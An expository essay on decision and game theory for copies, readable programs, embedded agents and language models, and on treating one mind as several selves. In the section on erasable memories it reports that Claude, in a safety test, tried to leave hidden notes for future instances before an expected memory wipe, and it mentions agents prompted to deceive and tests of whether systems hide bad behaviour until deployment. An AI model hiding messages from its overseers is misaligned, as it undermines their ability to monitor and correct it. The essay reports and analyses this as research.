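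Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect if it takes that action. An agent that cooperates should expect its copy to cooperate too, and so to receive 3, while an agent that defects should expect 1. Only these two outcomes are possible, so neither agent can get the 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The causal argument that defection is better whatever the copy does resembles the reasoning of a student who thinks that they will either pass or fail, and would rather not have studied in either case. Everyone agrees that the student is wrong, because whether they pass depends on whether they study. Evidential theorists say that the copy's choice depends on the agent's in a way that matters just as much, even though neither choice causes the other.

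They also have an answer to the coffee example. Coffee lovers can notice their craving, and once they have, drinking a cup gives them no further evidence about their genes. But an agent's decision remains evidence about its copy's decision whatever the agent knows beforehand, because both decisions come from the same reasoning. If a deterministic procedure outputs "defect" for one copy, it must output "defect" for the other.

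Causal theorists can accept that the copies will never choose differently from one another. Any agent that deliberates has to consider options it will not take, and they think it should ask what would happen if its own action changed and nothing else did. The main dispute is whether this is the right question for copies. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, has the agent ask instead what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs. This also leads copies to cooperate.

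The evidential argument can also apply to inexact copies. If an agent thinks the other will match its choice with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Under the causal argument, the agent should defect at any value of p.

### Programs that read each other

When programs can read each other, even a causal reasoner may have reason to cooperate, because a player's choice of program affects what the opponent's program does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the standard model, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's code as input and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a combination of programs in which no player could gain by submitting a different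 one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

This is formally still a Nash equilibrium, but of a larger game in which the strategies are programs. Myerson's answer to Cournot's critics applies here too, since a player who reacts to an opponent has more strategies to choose from. The players still choose their programs independently, even though the programs react to each other.

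Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that independent mixed strategies could produce, provided that each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, so the programs could enforce an arrangement in which the column player always cooperates and the row player defects half the time, giving the row player an average of 4 and the column player 1.5. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, and the added equilibria worsen the problem of equilibrium selection.

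Comparing texts is also fragile. If two programmers write the same program but name a variable differently, the programs will defect against each other. To avoid this, a program has to predict what its opponent will do, which is difficult when the opponent can be any program. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which the three highest-placed programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

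### Proofs and simulations

One repair is for the program to look for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, but Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* how a theorem from mathematical logic resolves this circularity.

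Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. P therefore has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate. Cooperation no longer depends on how the programmer wrote the code, as long as the proof search can handle it. A program that always defects cannot exploit FairBot, because no sound system will prove that the program cooperates.

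Proofs about arbitrary programs are often impossible to find, and Cooper and colleagues note that this is a particular problem for large neural networks. Instead of looking for a proof, a program can run its opponent and copy its move. Two programs that always did this would run each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld solved the problem of this endless loop in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

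If ε is 0.05 and both players submit this program, the chain of simulations averages 20 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each earlier program copies the choice it simulated, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always defects against this program earns 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. An opponent also can't gain by defecting only some of the time, because it will sometimes defect in the simulation and the program will copy that choice.

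The two repairs are compatible. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that a simulation-based program and a proof-based one can cooperate with each other in equilibrium, although their code has almost nothing in common.

Simulation gets harder with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε further runs on average. For small ε this is nearly two, so the runs multiply and may never end. Running only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help, because if that opponent defects, the program can't tell whether it is cheating or punishing a third player who cheated first.

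Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε and treats the count as the number of rounds already played in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it makes an opening move. Otherwise, it reconstructs the earlier rounds by running all the programs with numbers removed from the start of the list, and responds to that history. They prove that such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

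How much of this applies to language models depends on what one agent can learn about another. Lin and colleagues point out that a network's weights are a poor substitute for source code, because another network cannot practically take them as input and work out what behaviour they produce. An agent can simulate its opponent without understanding it, but it needs the opponent's weights and prompt, and it must be sure that the program it ran is the one that will act.

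### Agents that predict themselves

Copies may not know that they are copies. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, describe agents that can learn that they are copies and act on it. Unlike Kalai and Lehrer's players, who have beliefs only about their opponents, an embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, and each hypothesis describes how everyone behaves, including the agent itself.

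The agent therefore predicts what will happen if it cooperates by giving more weight to the universes in which an agent like itself would cooperate at this point. If its opponent also tends to cooperate in those universes, its own cooperation is evidence that the opponent will cooperate. The players still choose independently within each universe, and the connection between their choices comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in.

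Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with two identical agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma but care only about the current round. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy. If the other is not its copy, the agent assumes that the other's strategy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

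Suppose both agents have defected in every round so far, and let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from the pool would have done so. If the players are copies, only one strategy had to come out that way, which has probability m. If they are independent, two did, which has probability m². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other player is a copy is now

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

If the other player is a copy, cooperating earns the agent 2 instead of 1. If not, cooperating earns it 1 less than defecting, whatever the other player does. The agent therefore cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be its copy.

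With α at 10 per cent, suppose that m is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two, 1/8 after three and 1/16 after four. The probability of a copy rises to 18, 31, 47 and 64 per cent. The agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth, because a long run of identical defections is unlikely between unrelated players. But if a fifth of the strategies in the pool would keep defecting for ever, the run never becomes strong enough evidence of a copy, and agents that start with α at 10 per cent never cooperate, because they would need to start above 1/6.

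The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α with Occam's razor, because describing a universe with two identical agents requires a description about half as long as describing one with two different agents.

They define two new equilibrium concepts for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best one given what it expects each of its actions to lead to, and it correctly predicts what actually happens, though its beliefs about actions it never takes can be wrong. An embedded equilibrium requires the agents to share a rule for what would follow from those actions. If the rule holds the other players' strategies fixed, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If the rule is that a copy would change its choice too, mutual cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is an embedded equilibrium. Mutual cooperation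 there is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who disobeys Aumann's mediator does not expect the others to disobey too.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded agents in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each agent gives positive probability to the actual universe, including its own behaviour in it. Each agent must also think it might take any of its available actions, because otherwise it could not work out what would follow from them. If the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

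These theorems assume that agents reason evidentially, so they do not settle the argument between causal and evidential reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also thought it fit current AI models better, since those models estimate how likely one thing is given another and are not built to calculate the effects of an intervention.

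The subjective concept also becomes too permissive outside simple repeated games. If agents do not know how their actions determine their rewards, any combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never test the belief or discover that it is wrong. A subjective version of Nash equilibrium that Kalai and Lehrer studied has the same problem.

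The agents in this theory are far from anything that exists. Meulemans and colleagues give their ideal agents a prior over all computable universes, and over universes that contain other agents of the same kind, so that the prior includes the true universe. One version relies on an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, even when those programs consult the same oracle. No real computer could do these calculations exactly. A language model resembles an embedded agent in that it can predict its own actions and other events in a single sequence of text, but it may not use its predictions about itself to decide what to do.

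### Language models against their own copies

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested whether language models take advantage of facing a copy. They used 13 models: two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model played one-round games against another instance of itself, with no communication. The researchers told each instance in the prompt that the other player ran the same model, and asked it to maximise its own reward. Each instance then gave a probability for every action. The researchers scored seven types of two-player game, with two to ten actions per player, and changed the order of the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination.

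The score compares the players' combined payoff, a, with three benchmarks: the best possible combined payoff O, the worst possible W, and N, the combined payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. A symmetric equilibrium is one in which both players use the same strategy. The score is

(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if it is lower,

so it runs from −1 for the worst outcome, through 0 for the benchmark equilibrium, to 1 for the best outcome.

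Gemini averaged between 0.77 and 1.00 for every number of actions and reached the best outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and Battle of the Sexes. The open models varied much more, and larger ones did not consistently do better.

Agents can beat this benchmark while still playing a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier coordination game, where matching on A gives each player 2 and matching on B gives each player 1, the worst symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one, with a combined payoff of 4/3. Two copies that both choose A score 1, and two that both choose B score 0.25. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. High scores in such games show that the copies settled on a good equilibrium, which two different models might also have done if one option stood out.

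The prisoner's dilemma is more informative because mutual defection is its only equilibrium, so any score above 0 means that at least one player sometimes cooperated. Most of the models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. However, the score can mislead about how much they cooperated. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies that each cooperated 38 per cent of the time would score 0.5. If one always cooperated and the other always defected, they would score 0.75. Sinishaw and colleagues report no comparison with models that did not know they were facing a copy, so the models may have cooperated because they recognised the connection between copies, or simply because they tend to cooperate, as Dresher and Flood's human players did.

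The most revealing failures came in anti-coordination games, where players gain by choosing differently. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, close to the worst outcome. Copies are at a disadvantage in these games because they reason in the same way. If both choose A with probability p, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/2 when p is 1/2. A model that understood its situation could have reported equal probabilities and scored 0, but these models put most of the probability on the same action as their copies.

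GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, which is impossible for two copies that use the same strategy, so its two instances must have responded to some difference between their positions. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the open models' failures to the lack of anything distinguishing the players, but they also describe the two instances as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts contained those labels, each instance could have chosen the option matching its number. Instances with different labels receive different inputs, so they are not exact copies in the sense that the evidential argument requires.

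The open models also played games between two teams of two or three instances each. The hosted models did not, because of the cost. In games with two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.59 when each team had to meet a target, but most models scored below 0 in three of the six types of game. In games with three actions, nearly every score was negative, and DeepSeek-R1's best score fell to 0.21.

### Language models that write readable programs

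Language models can also take part in program games by writing the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can predict what a program will do from its code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6 per cent of the time, and still 84.2 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Its predictions therefore did not depend much on recognising a famous strategy by name.

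Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, based on the open model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. The agents then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, for ten versions in all. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

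The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and agents of every kind generally earned most against the cooperative ones. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous choice. The agents still adapted to their opponents when they rewrote their programs, but the programs themselves increasingly relied on the history of play, which they could have used even if the code had not been readable.

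Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the outcome as an approximate program equilibrium, but their evidence for this is limited. They simulated a population in which the kinds of agent that earned more became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable, while in the Coin Game the agents that only maximised their payoff took over. The simulation compared only three sets of instructions, but in a program equilibrium no player can gain by switching to any other program. Two plain tit-for-tat programs would not meet this condition. Each earns 30 over ten rounds, but a player who switched to a program that cooperates nine times and then defects would earn 32.

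Glass's dictator game describes strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. One player, the dictator, reads a document describing the other player's strategy, then either splits an endowment of 60 equally or keeps all of it. Glass wrote nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 apply each one against every other and against itself. Payoffs are logarithmic, so the recipient gains about five times as much from a split as the dictator loses. The strategy that always kept the whole endowment scored lowest, with 40.4 points. A strategy that shared only with those who would share with it scored highest, with 59.1.

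Writing strategies in prose avoids the fragility of requiring identical texts, since a reader can recognise the same rule in different words. When Glass had two models judge the same 81 encounters, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 and Claude Fable 5 in 78. But players who understood each other's rules did not always cooperate. One strategy took from players who shared unconditionally, because such players make selfishness profitable, and another took from anyone who would exploit unconditional sharers. These two strategies took from each other, although both were willing to share with other conditional cooperators.

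If every player always takes, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is still a Nash equilibrium. Mutual taking also remains possible when both players use the winning strategy, which is to share only if the other would. Both sharing and both taking are consistent with that rule, and the players shared because the language model that judged the game resolved this circularity in favor of sharing.

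## The view that a single mind is itself a game among its parts

Two copies of a program are separate players, even if they reason alike. Some theorists also treat a single agent as several players, either its selves at different times or the processes inside it, and look for an equilibrium among them. Economists first used this idea to explain why people make plans and then break them.

### Selves that want different things

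Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans how much to consume over time and can reconsider later. The person gives less weight to more distant satisfactions. This weight rises as the satisfactions get closer, so the best plan can change even if nothing unexpected happens. Strotz concluded that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

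Suppose a person has to do an unpleasant job on one of three days. It takes 3 units of effort on day 1, 4 on day 2 and 7 on day 3. The person counts today's effort in full and any later effort at half, so the costs look like this:

| | Job on day 1 | Job on day 2 | Job on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen from day 1** | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| **Seen from day 2** | – | 4 | 3.5 |

On day 1, the best plan is to do the job on day 2, but on day 2 the person would rather wait. If the person on each day is a separate player, this plan is not an equilibrium, because the day 2 player does better by waiting. Working backwards gives the equilibrium. The day 3 player has no choice but to do the job, and the day 2 player would wait. The day 1 player is therefore choosing between doing the job now, at a cost of 3, and leaving it until day 3, at a cost of 3.5, and so does it now.

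People who do not foresee their change of mind, whom Strotz called spendthrifts, put the job off twice and end up with the cost of 7. Those who do foresee it can plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan they will actually follow. They can also commit themselves in advance. If the person agrees on day 1 to pay a fine of 1 for not doing the job on day 2, waiting will then cost 4.5 instead of 3.5, and the original plan will hold. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used.

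He proved that people will keep to their plans without such help only if they discount the future at a constant rate. If each day of delay halved the weight of a cost, the three costs would look like 3, 2 and 1.75 from day 1, and the last two would look like 4 and 3.5 from day 2. The person would plan to wait until day 3 and would keep to that plan on day 2.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, build on an example from Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973) to show that consistent planning can have no solution when there are infinitely many options. For instance, an earlier self may want to spend as much as possible while staying below 50, because a later self would give up on the budget at 50. The earlier self has no best choice, since for any amount below 50 a slightly larger one is better. Peleg and Yaari proposed looking for a Nash equilibrium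 among the selves instead, but there can also be too many equilibria. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, found that when discount rates are not constant, equilibrium among the selves does not determine the long-run outcome of a standard model of economic growth.

### Self-control as bargaining

The psychiatrist George Ainslie used the conflict between selves to explain willpower. In *Willpower with and without effort* (Ainslie, 2021), he cites experiments on people and other animals in which the value of a reward falls with delay along a hyperbola:

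value = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. Let k be 1 with delay in days, and suppose a person can have 60 on one day or 100 the day after. Two days in advance, these are worth 60/3 = 20 and 100/4 = 25, so the person intends to wait for the 100. When the day comes, the 60 is worth 60 and the 100 is worth only 50, so the person takes the 60.

Ainslie argues that people can resist the small reward by treating the present choice as a test case for later ones, a strategy he calls resolve. Suppose the same choice comes up every two days, and the person expects to repeat today's choice the next three times. Four small rewards are worth 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6 = 100.6, and four large ones are worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 = 104.2, so waiting is now the better choice.

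This resembles cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each self would do best if it took the 60 and later selves held out, but those later selves will remember the lapse and have less reason to expect their own successors to hold out. Unlike copies in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, later selves can observe earlier choices, so even a causal reasoner can have a reason to keep a resolution.

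Ainslie distinguishes resolve from suppression, in which a person keeps their attention off a temptation. He compares the competing interests in a person to factions in a legislature. Resolve is like a faction attaching an unpopular measure to a popular bill, and suppression is like a faction refusing to recognise its opponents while it holds the floor.

The evidence for hyperbolic discounting is mixed. Ainslie acknowledges that a constant discount rate fits the financial choices of about half of adult subjects better than a hyperbolic curve does. He suggests that these people have learned to compensate for an inborn tendency to discount hyperbolically, but their choices would look the same if they had come to discount at a constant rate.

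### Selves that want the same thing

Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) introduced another way to divide a player, the agent normal form. It assigns a separate player to each information set, a group of situations the original player cannot tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) explain in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that when there is only one decision-maker, all these players receive the same payoff. Unlike Strotz's selves, they therefore never disagree about which outcome is best.

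If the decision-maker never forgets anything, the division makes no difference. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the outcomes of the best single plans are exactly those of the sequential equilibria among the players. (Sequential equilibrium extends subgame perfection to players with limited information.)

Forgetting changes this. Suppose a person chooses A or B on Monday and again on Tuesday, and gets 2 for choosing A twice, 1 for choosing B twice and 0 otherwise. A person who remembers choosing A will choose it again, so A is the right choice on Monday. If the person will forget Monday's choice, their Monday and Tuesday selves are in the same position as the two players in the earlier coordination game, so choosing B twice is also an equilibrium.

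### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example involves a more severe kind of forgetting. A driver has to take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed an exit.

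A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Randomising does better. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of passing both is p² and the chance of getting home is p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose the driver has adopted this plan and reaches an exit. Every trip includes the first exit, and two-thirds of trips include the second, so over many trips three-fifths of the driver's visits are to the first. The driver therefore thinks there is a 3/5 chance that this is the first exit. A driver who could choose a new p for the rest of the trip would expect

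3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (p + 4(1 − p)) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, while keeping to 2/3 gives only 1.6. The driver therefore wants to abandon the plan that was best at the start, although the driver's preferences are the same and reaching an exit was always certain. The only plan the driver would not want to change at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 at the start of the trip.

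Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a reply that treats each visit to an exit as a separate player. The player at this exit controls only the present action and assumes that any later visit will follow the original plan. Exiting is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its average value is 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing at the first exit leads to another visit, with a 1/3 chance of getting 4 and a 2/3 chance of getting 1, so it is worth 2. Continuing at the second exit is worth 1. The average value of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two actions are equally good, so the player has no reason to depart from the plan.

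Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit can choose the action only at that exit. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that the problem should have been set up with separate decision-makers. The LessWrong article *absent minded driver dilemma* objects that if both actions are equally good, the driver has no reason to continue with probability 2/3 in particular. The same is true of any mixed equilibrium. The value 2/3 is special because if the driver were more likely than that to continue at the other exit, exiting would be better at this one, and if the driver were less likely to, continuing would be better.

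Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) objected in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. If each is equally likely to come first, the average payoff is 2, which a single absent-minded driver could not achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein also asked why a driver should believe that changing the action now is no evidence of what the same driver will do later in identical circumstances.

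Causal and evidential theorists also disagree on that question in cases involving copies. The driver's argument for revising the plan awkwardly assumes that the new probability applies to this visit and any later one but not to a visit already made. If it applied only to this visit, the driver would have no reason to change. If it applied to the whole trip, the best probability would again be 2/3.

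### Agents with erasable memories

Drivers can usually count exits, and Piccione and Rubinstein had to rule out written reminders to create their problem. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) see such problems returning with AI agents. A developer can delete an agent's memory and run it again on the same input, and the agent then can't tell the first run from the second.

An agent might also influence its own memory. Hadfield and Koh report that in one of Anthropic's safety tests, its model Claude expected its memory to be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. Such a note could be very valuable, since a mark at the first exit would raise the driver's payoff from 4/3 to 4. But if other people can edit the notes, the agent must also consider whether a note is genuine, and the editor becomes another player.

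Hadfield and Koh suggest that an agent could gain an advantage over others by choosing not to record something, though they see no value in this for an agent acting alone. Board found in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* that an agent with more information may do worse even in variants of the driver's one-person problem. Forgetting can also help developers. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) on using an AI system's imperfect memory to test whether its aims match those of the people deploying it. A system that can't tell a test from real use can't hold back its bad behaviour until it is deployed.

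### The consensus game

A game among parts can also be a method of computation. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) noted that a language model may answer a question and then reject that answer when asked whether it is correct. They treated the two procedures as players, a generator and a discriminator, and used an equilibrium between them to choose an answer.

The game starts with a random draw of "correct" or "incorrect", which only the generator sees. The generator then picks an answer from a fixed list to match the draw. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the draw, and both players get 1 if the guess is right. However, the players can agree without being truthful. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, in one equilibrium the generator answers "Nairobi" for "correct" and "Honolulu" for "incorrect", and the discriminator reads the answers that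 way.

To exclude such equilibria, Jacob and colleagues penalised each player for moving away from the model's original probabilities. They then ran a regret-minimising algorithm for 5,000 rounds. With their settings, the generator's final probability for an answer, when asked for a correct one, is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(5d),

where d is the discriminator's probability that the answer is correct. This is the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium, except that it starts from the model's own probabilities instead of equal ones. Suppose the generator originally gives Chicago 60 per cent and Honolulu 40 per cent, while the discriminator gives them a 0.4 and 0.8 chance of being correct. If the discriminator's view stayed fixed, the generator's probability for Honolulu would rise to 83 per cent. In the actual game, the discriminator adjusts too.

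The experiments used two early LLaMA models, which are far weaker than current systems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the larger model, which has 13 billion parameters. The rescaled generator compares how likely an answer is when the prompt asks for a correct answer with how likely it is when the prompt asks for an incorrect one.

| Test | Generator | Rescaled generator | Discriminator | Equilibrium |
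|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| Reading (RACE-High) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness and honesty (HHH) | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The equilibrium method scored highest on the first three tests, but much of the improvement in science and reading came from the rescaling, before the players had adjusted to each other. On the fourth test, the discriminator alone scored much higher, although different penalties raised the equilibrium method's score to 70.6. On grade-school mathematics, the equilibrium method scored 23.0 per cent, barely more than the 22.5 per cent from taking a majority vote among the model's answers.

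### When a part is a player

Calling a part a player is informative only if the part has its own payoff and makes choices that respond to it. A routine that sorts a list affects what a program does, but no outcome is better or worse for the routine. One test is to change only the part's payoff and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

The selves in the three-day example meet this standard because they rank the outcomes differently and a fine changes what the day 2 self does. Ainslie's factions are harder to classify. Each favours a particular reward, but the person chooses between the rewards, so a faction may be only a name for one of the person's motives.

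Even real differences between selves may not show in behaviour. A person who plans consistently does the job on day 1, but so does a person with no present bias who wants to minimise effort. Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives general conditions under which a single unchanging utility function accounts for the choices of someone whose tastes change. Willingness to pay for commitment is better evidence of conflict, because the person with no present bias would never pay to restrict their later choices. But Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation explains commitment without multiple selves. In their theory, one person has stable preferences over menus, and may prefer a menu without chocolate because resisting chocolate takes effort.

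When the parts share a payoff, the case for modeling the mind as a game is weaker. A single objective already identifies the best plan for the driver, and treating each visit as a player only explains why the driver would not depart from it. Equilibrium is more useful when forgetful selves get stuck on B, because the shared objective alone would predict A. It explains how an agent can fail to reach the outcome that all its parts prefer.

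By this standard, the players in the consensus game are components. Jacob and colleagues assigned the payoffs, and a separate algorithm adjusted the probabilities while the language model stayed the same. The researchers note that this is a potential game, meaning that a single function rises whenever either player gains by changing its strategy. Here that function is the shared payoff minus both penalties. An engineer could have started from this function and never mentioned players. Dividing the problem between two players does make it easy to compute, because the algorithm can update each one separately.

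## The view that equilibrium does not describe how a mind reasons

The consensus game improved some answers even though neither of its players reasoned about the other. Critics of game theory think that, more generally, an equilibrium may be worth calculating but is a poor description of how any mind, human or artificial, decides what to do.

### An answer without the reasoning

Game theorists call Nash equilibrium a solution concept, meaning a rule that takes a game's payoffs and returns the combinations of strategies that count as solutions. The rule contains no steps for a player to follow. Critics object that this treats the player as a black box, since a player then counts as reasoning well as long as it arrives at the solution, however it got there.

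Later work models what players know and believe, but critics think it still doesn't describe how they reason, because it takes their beliefs from the solution too. In the zero-sum game with Top and Bottom, the row player assigns Left a probability of 2/7 without having watched the column player or learned anything about their habits. This is the only probability consistent with the players' knowing each other's beliefs. People normally start with an opinion of their opponent and reason from it, whereas here the theorist works out which opinion the player must already hold.

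Von Neumann himself may have lost interest in solutions of this kind. The historian Philip Mirowski argued in *Machine Dreams* (2002) that in his last decade von Neumann gradually replaced game theory with the theory of automata as a general account of rationality. Automata theory describes the steps a machine takes from input to output, which a solution concept leaves out. Mirowski also reports that von Neumann explicitly rejected Nash equilibrium as a reasonable solution. In *Games Economists Play* (2002), a critical review of the book in the Mises Review, David Gordon calls this a valuable historical point but finds no evidence that von Neumann wanted economists to study automata instead.

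Game theorists can reply that they also study processes. Regret matching, for example, specifies what a player does after every round, and in two-player zero-sum games it brings average play to equilibrium. In other games the process may not lead to equilibrium, so a theorist who knows only the equilibrium may not know what the players will do.

### Starting from a prior

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) questioned whether players need a solution concept at all. They took the subjective view that a probability is a person's own degree of belief. A player can then assign probabilities to the opponent's choices, as with any other uncertain event, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. A row player who thinks Left is 60 per cent likely chooses Top without using the equilibrium probabilities.

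Some of game theory's main distinctions matter less on this view, because a player does the same calculation whether or not the game is zero-sum and however many players there are. Repetition matters more, because earlier rounds are evidence about the opponent. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, credits Kadane and Larkey with the point that rational players can use all their evidence about one another without reaching a Nash equilibrium or any other particular solution.

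John Harsanyi, who had brought private information into game theory, replied in the same journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He argued that rejecting solution concepts ignores important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He thought the theory could help players form reasonable expectations even when they doubted each other's rationality.

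He was right that a sensible prior should use this information. But the information may not be enough to reach equilibrium. In Bernheim's four-by-four game, it leaves three strategies for each player. To get further, the players must also agree on what rationality recommends. Game theorists usually defend this assumption with Aumann's argument that rational people cannot agree to disagree, because each should treat the other's different opinion as evidence. Hargreaves Heap (2017), in *Game Theory: What It Reveals About What Is Wrong With Mainstream Economics*, answers that scientists with much the same information hold different theories without being called irrational.

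Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, takes a position between the two sides. He imagines players who reveal their payoffs by offering small bets. A player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma must prefer the payoffs from cooperating to those from defecting. She should therefore accept a bet that pays her the cooperation payoff minus the defection payoff and is void if she defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she loses 2 if the other player cooperates (3 − 5) and 1 if the other player defects (0 − 1). Anyone who takes the opposite side therefore wins whenever she cooperates and never loses.

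An outcome is jointly coherent if no combination of such bets lets an observer profit from it without risk. The jointly coherent outcomes are exactly those that can occur in some correlated equilibrium. This standard is loose enough that even a mismatch in the coordination game meets it, because the mixed equilibrium gives a mismatch some probability. Nau also shows that if the players dislike risk, the equilibrium probabilities combine their beliefs with how much they value an extra unit of money in each outcome. An observer can therefore fit an equilibrium to the players even though its probabilities match no player's beliefs.

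### Nothing at stake

Some critics regard a language model's payoffs as meaningless because losing a game has no material consequences for it. A reader of the blog Strange Loop Canon argued that agents and their operators need real stakes before they count as market participants, and suggested that operators post a bond on their agents' behalf.

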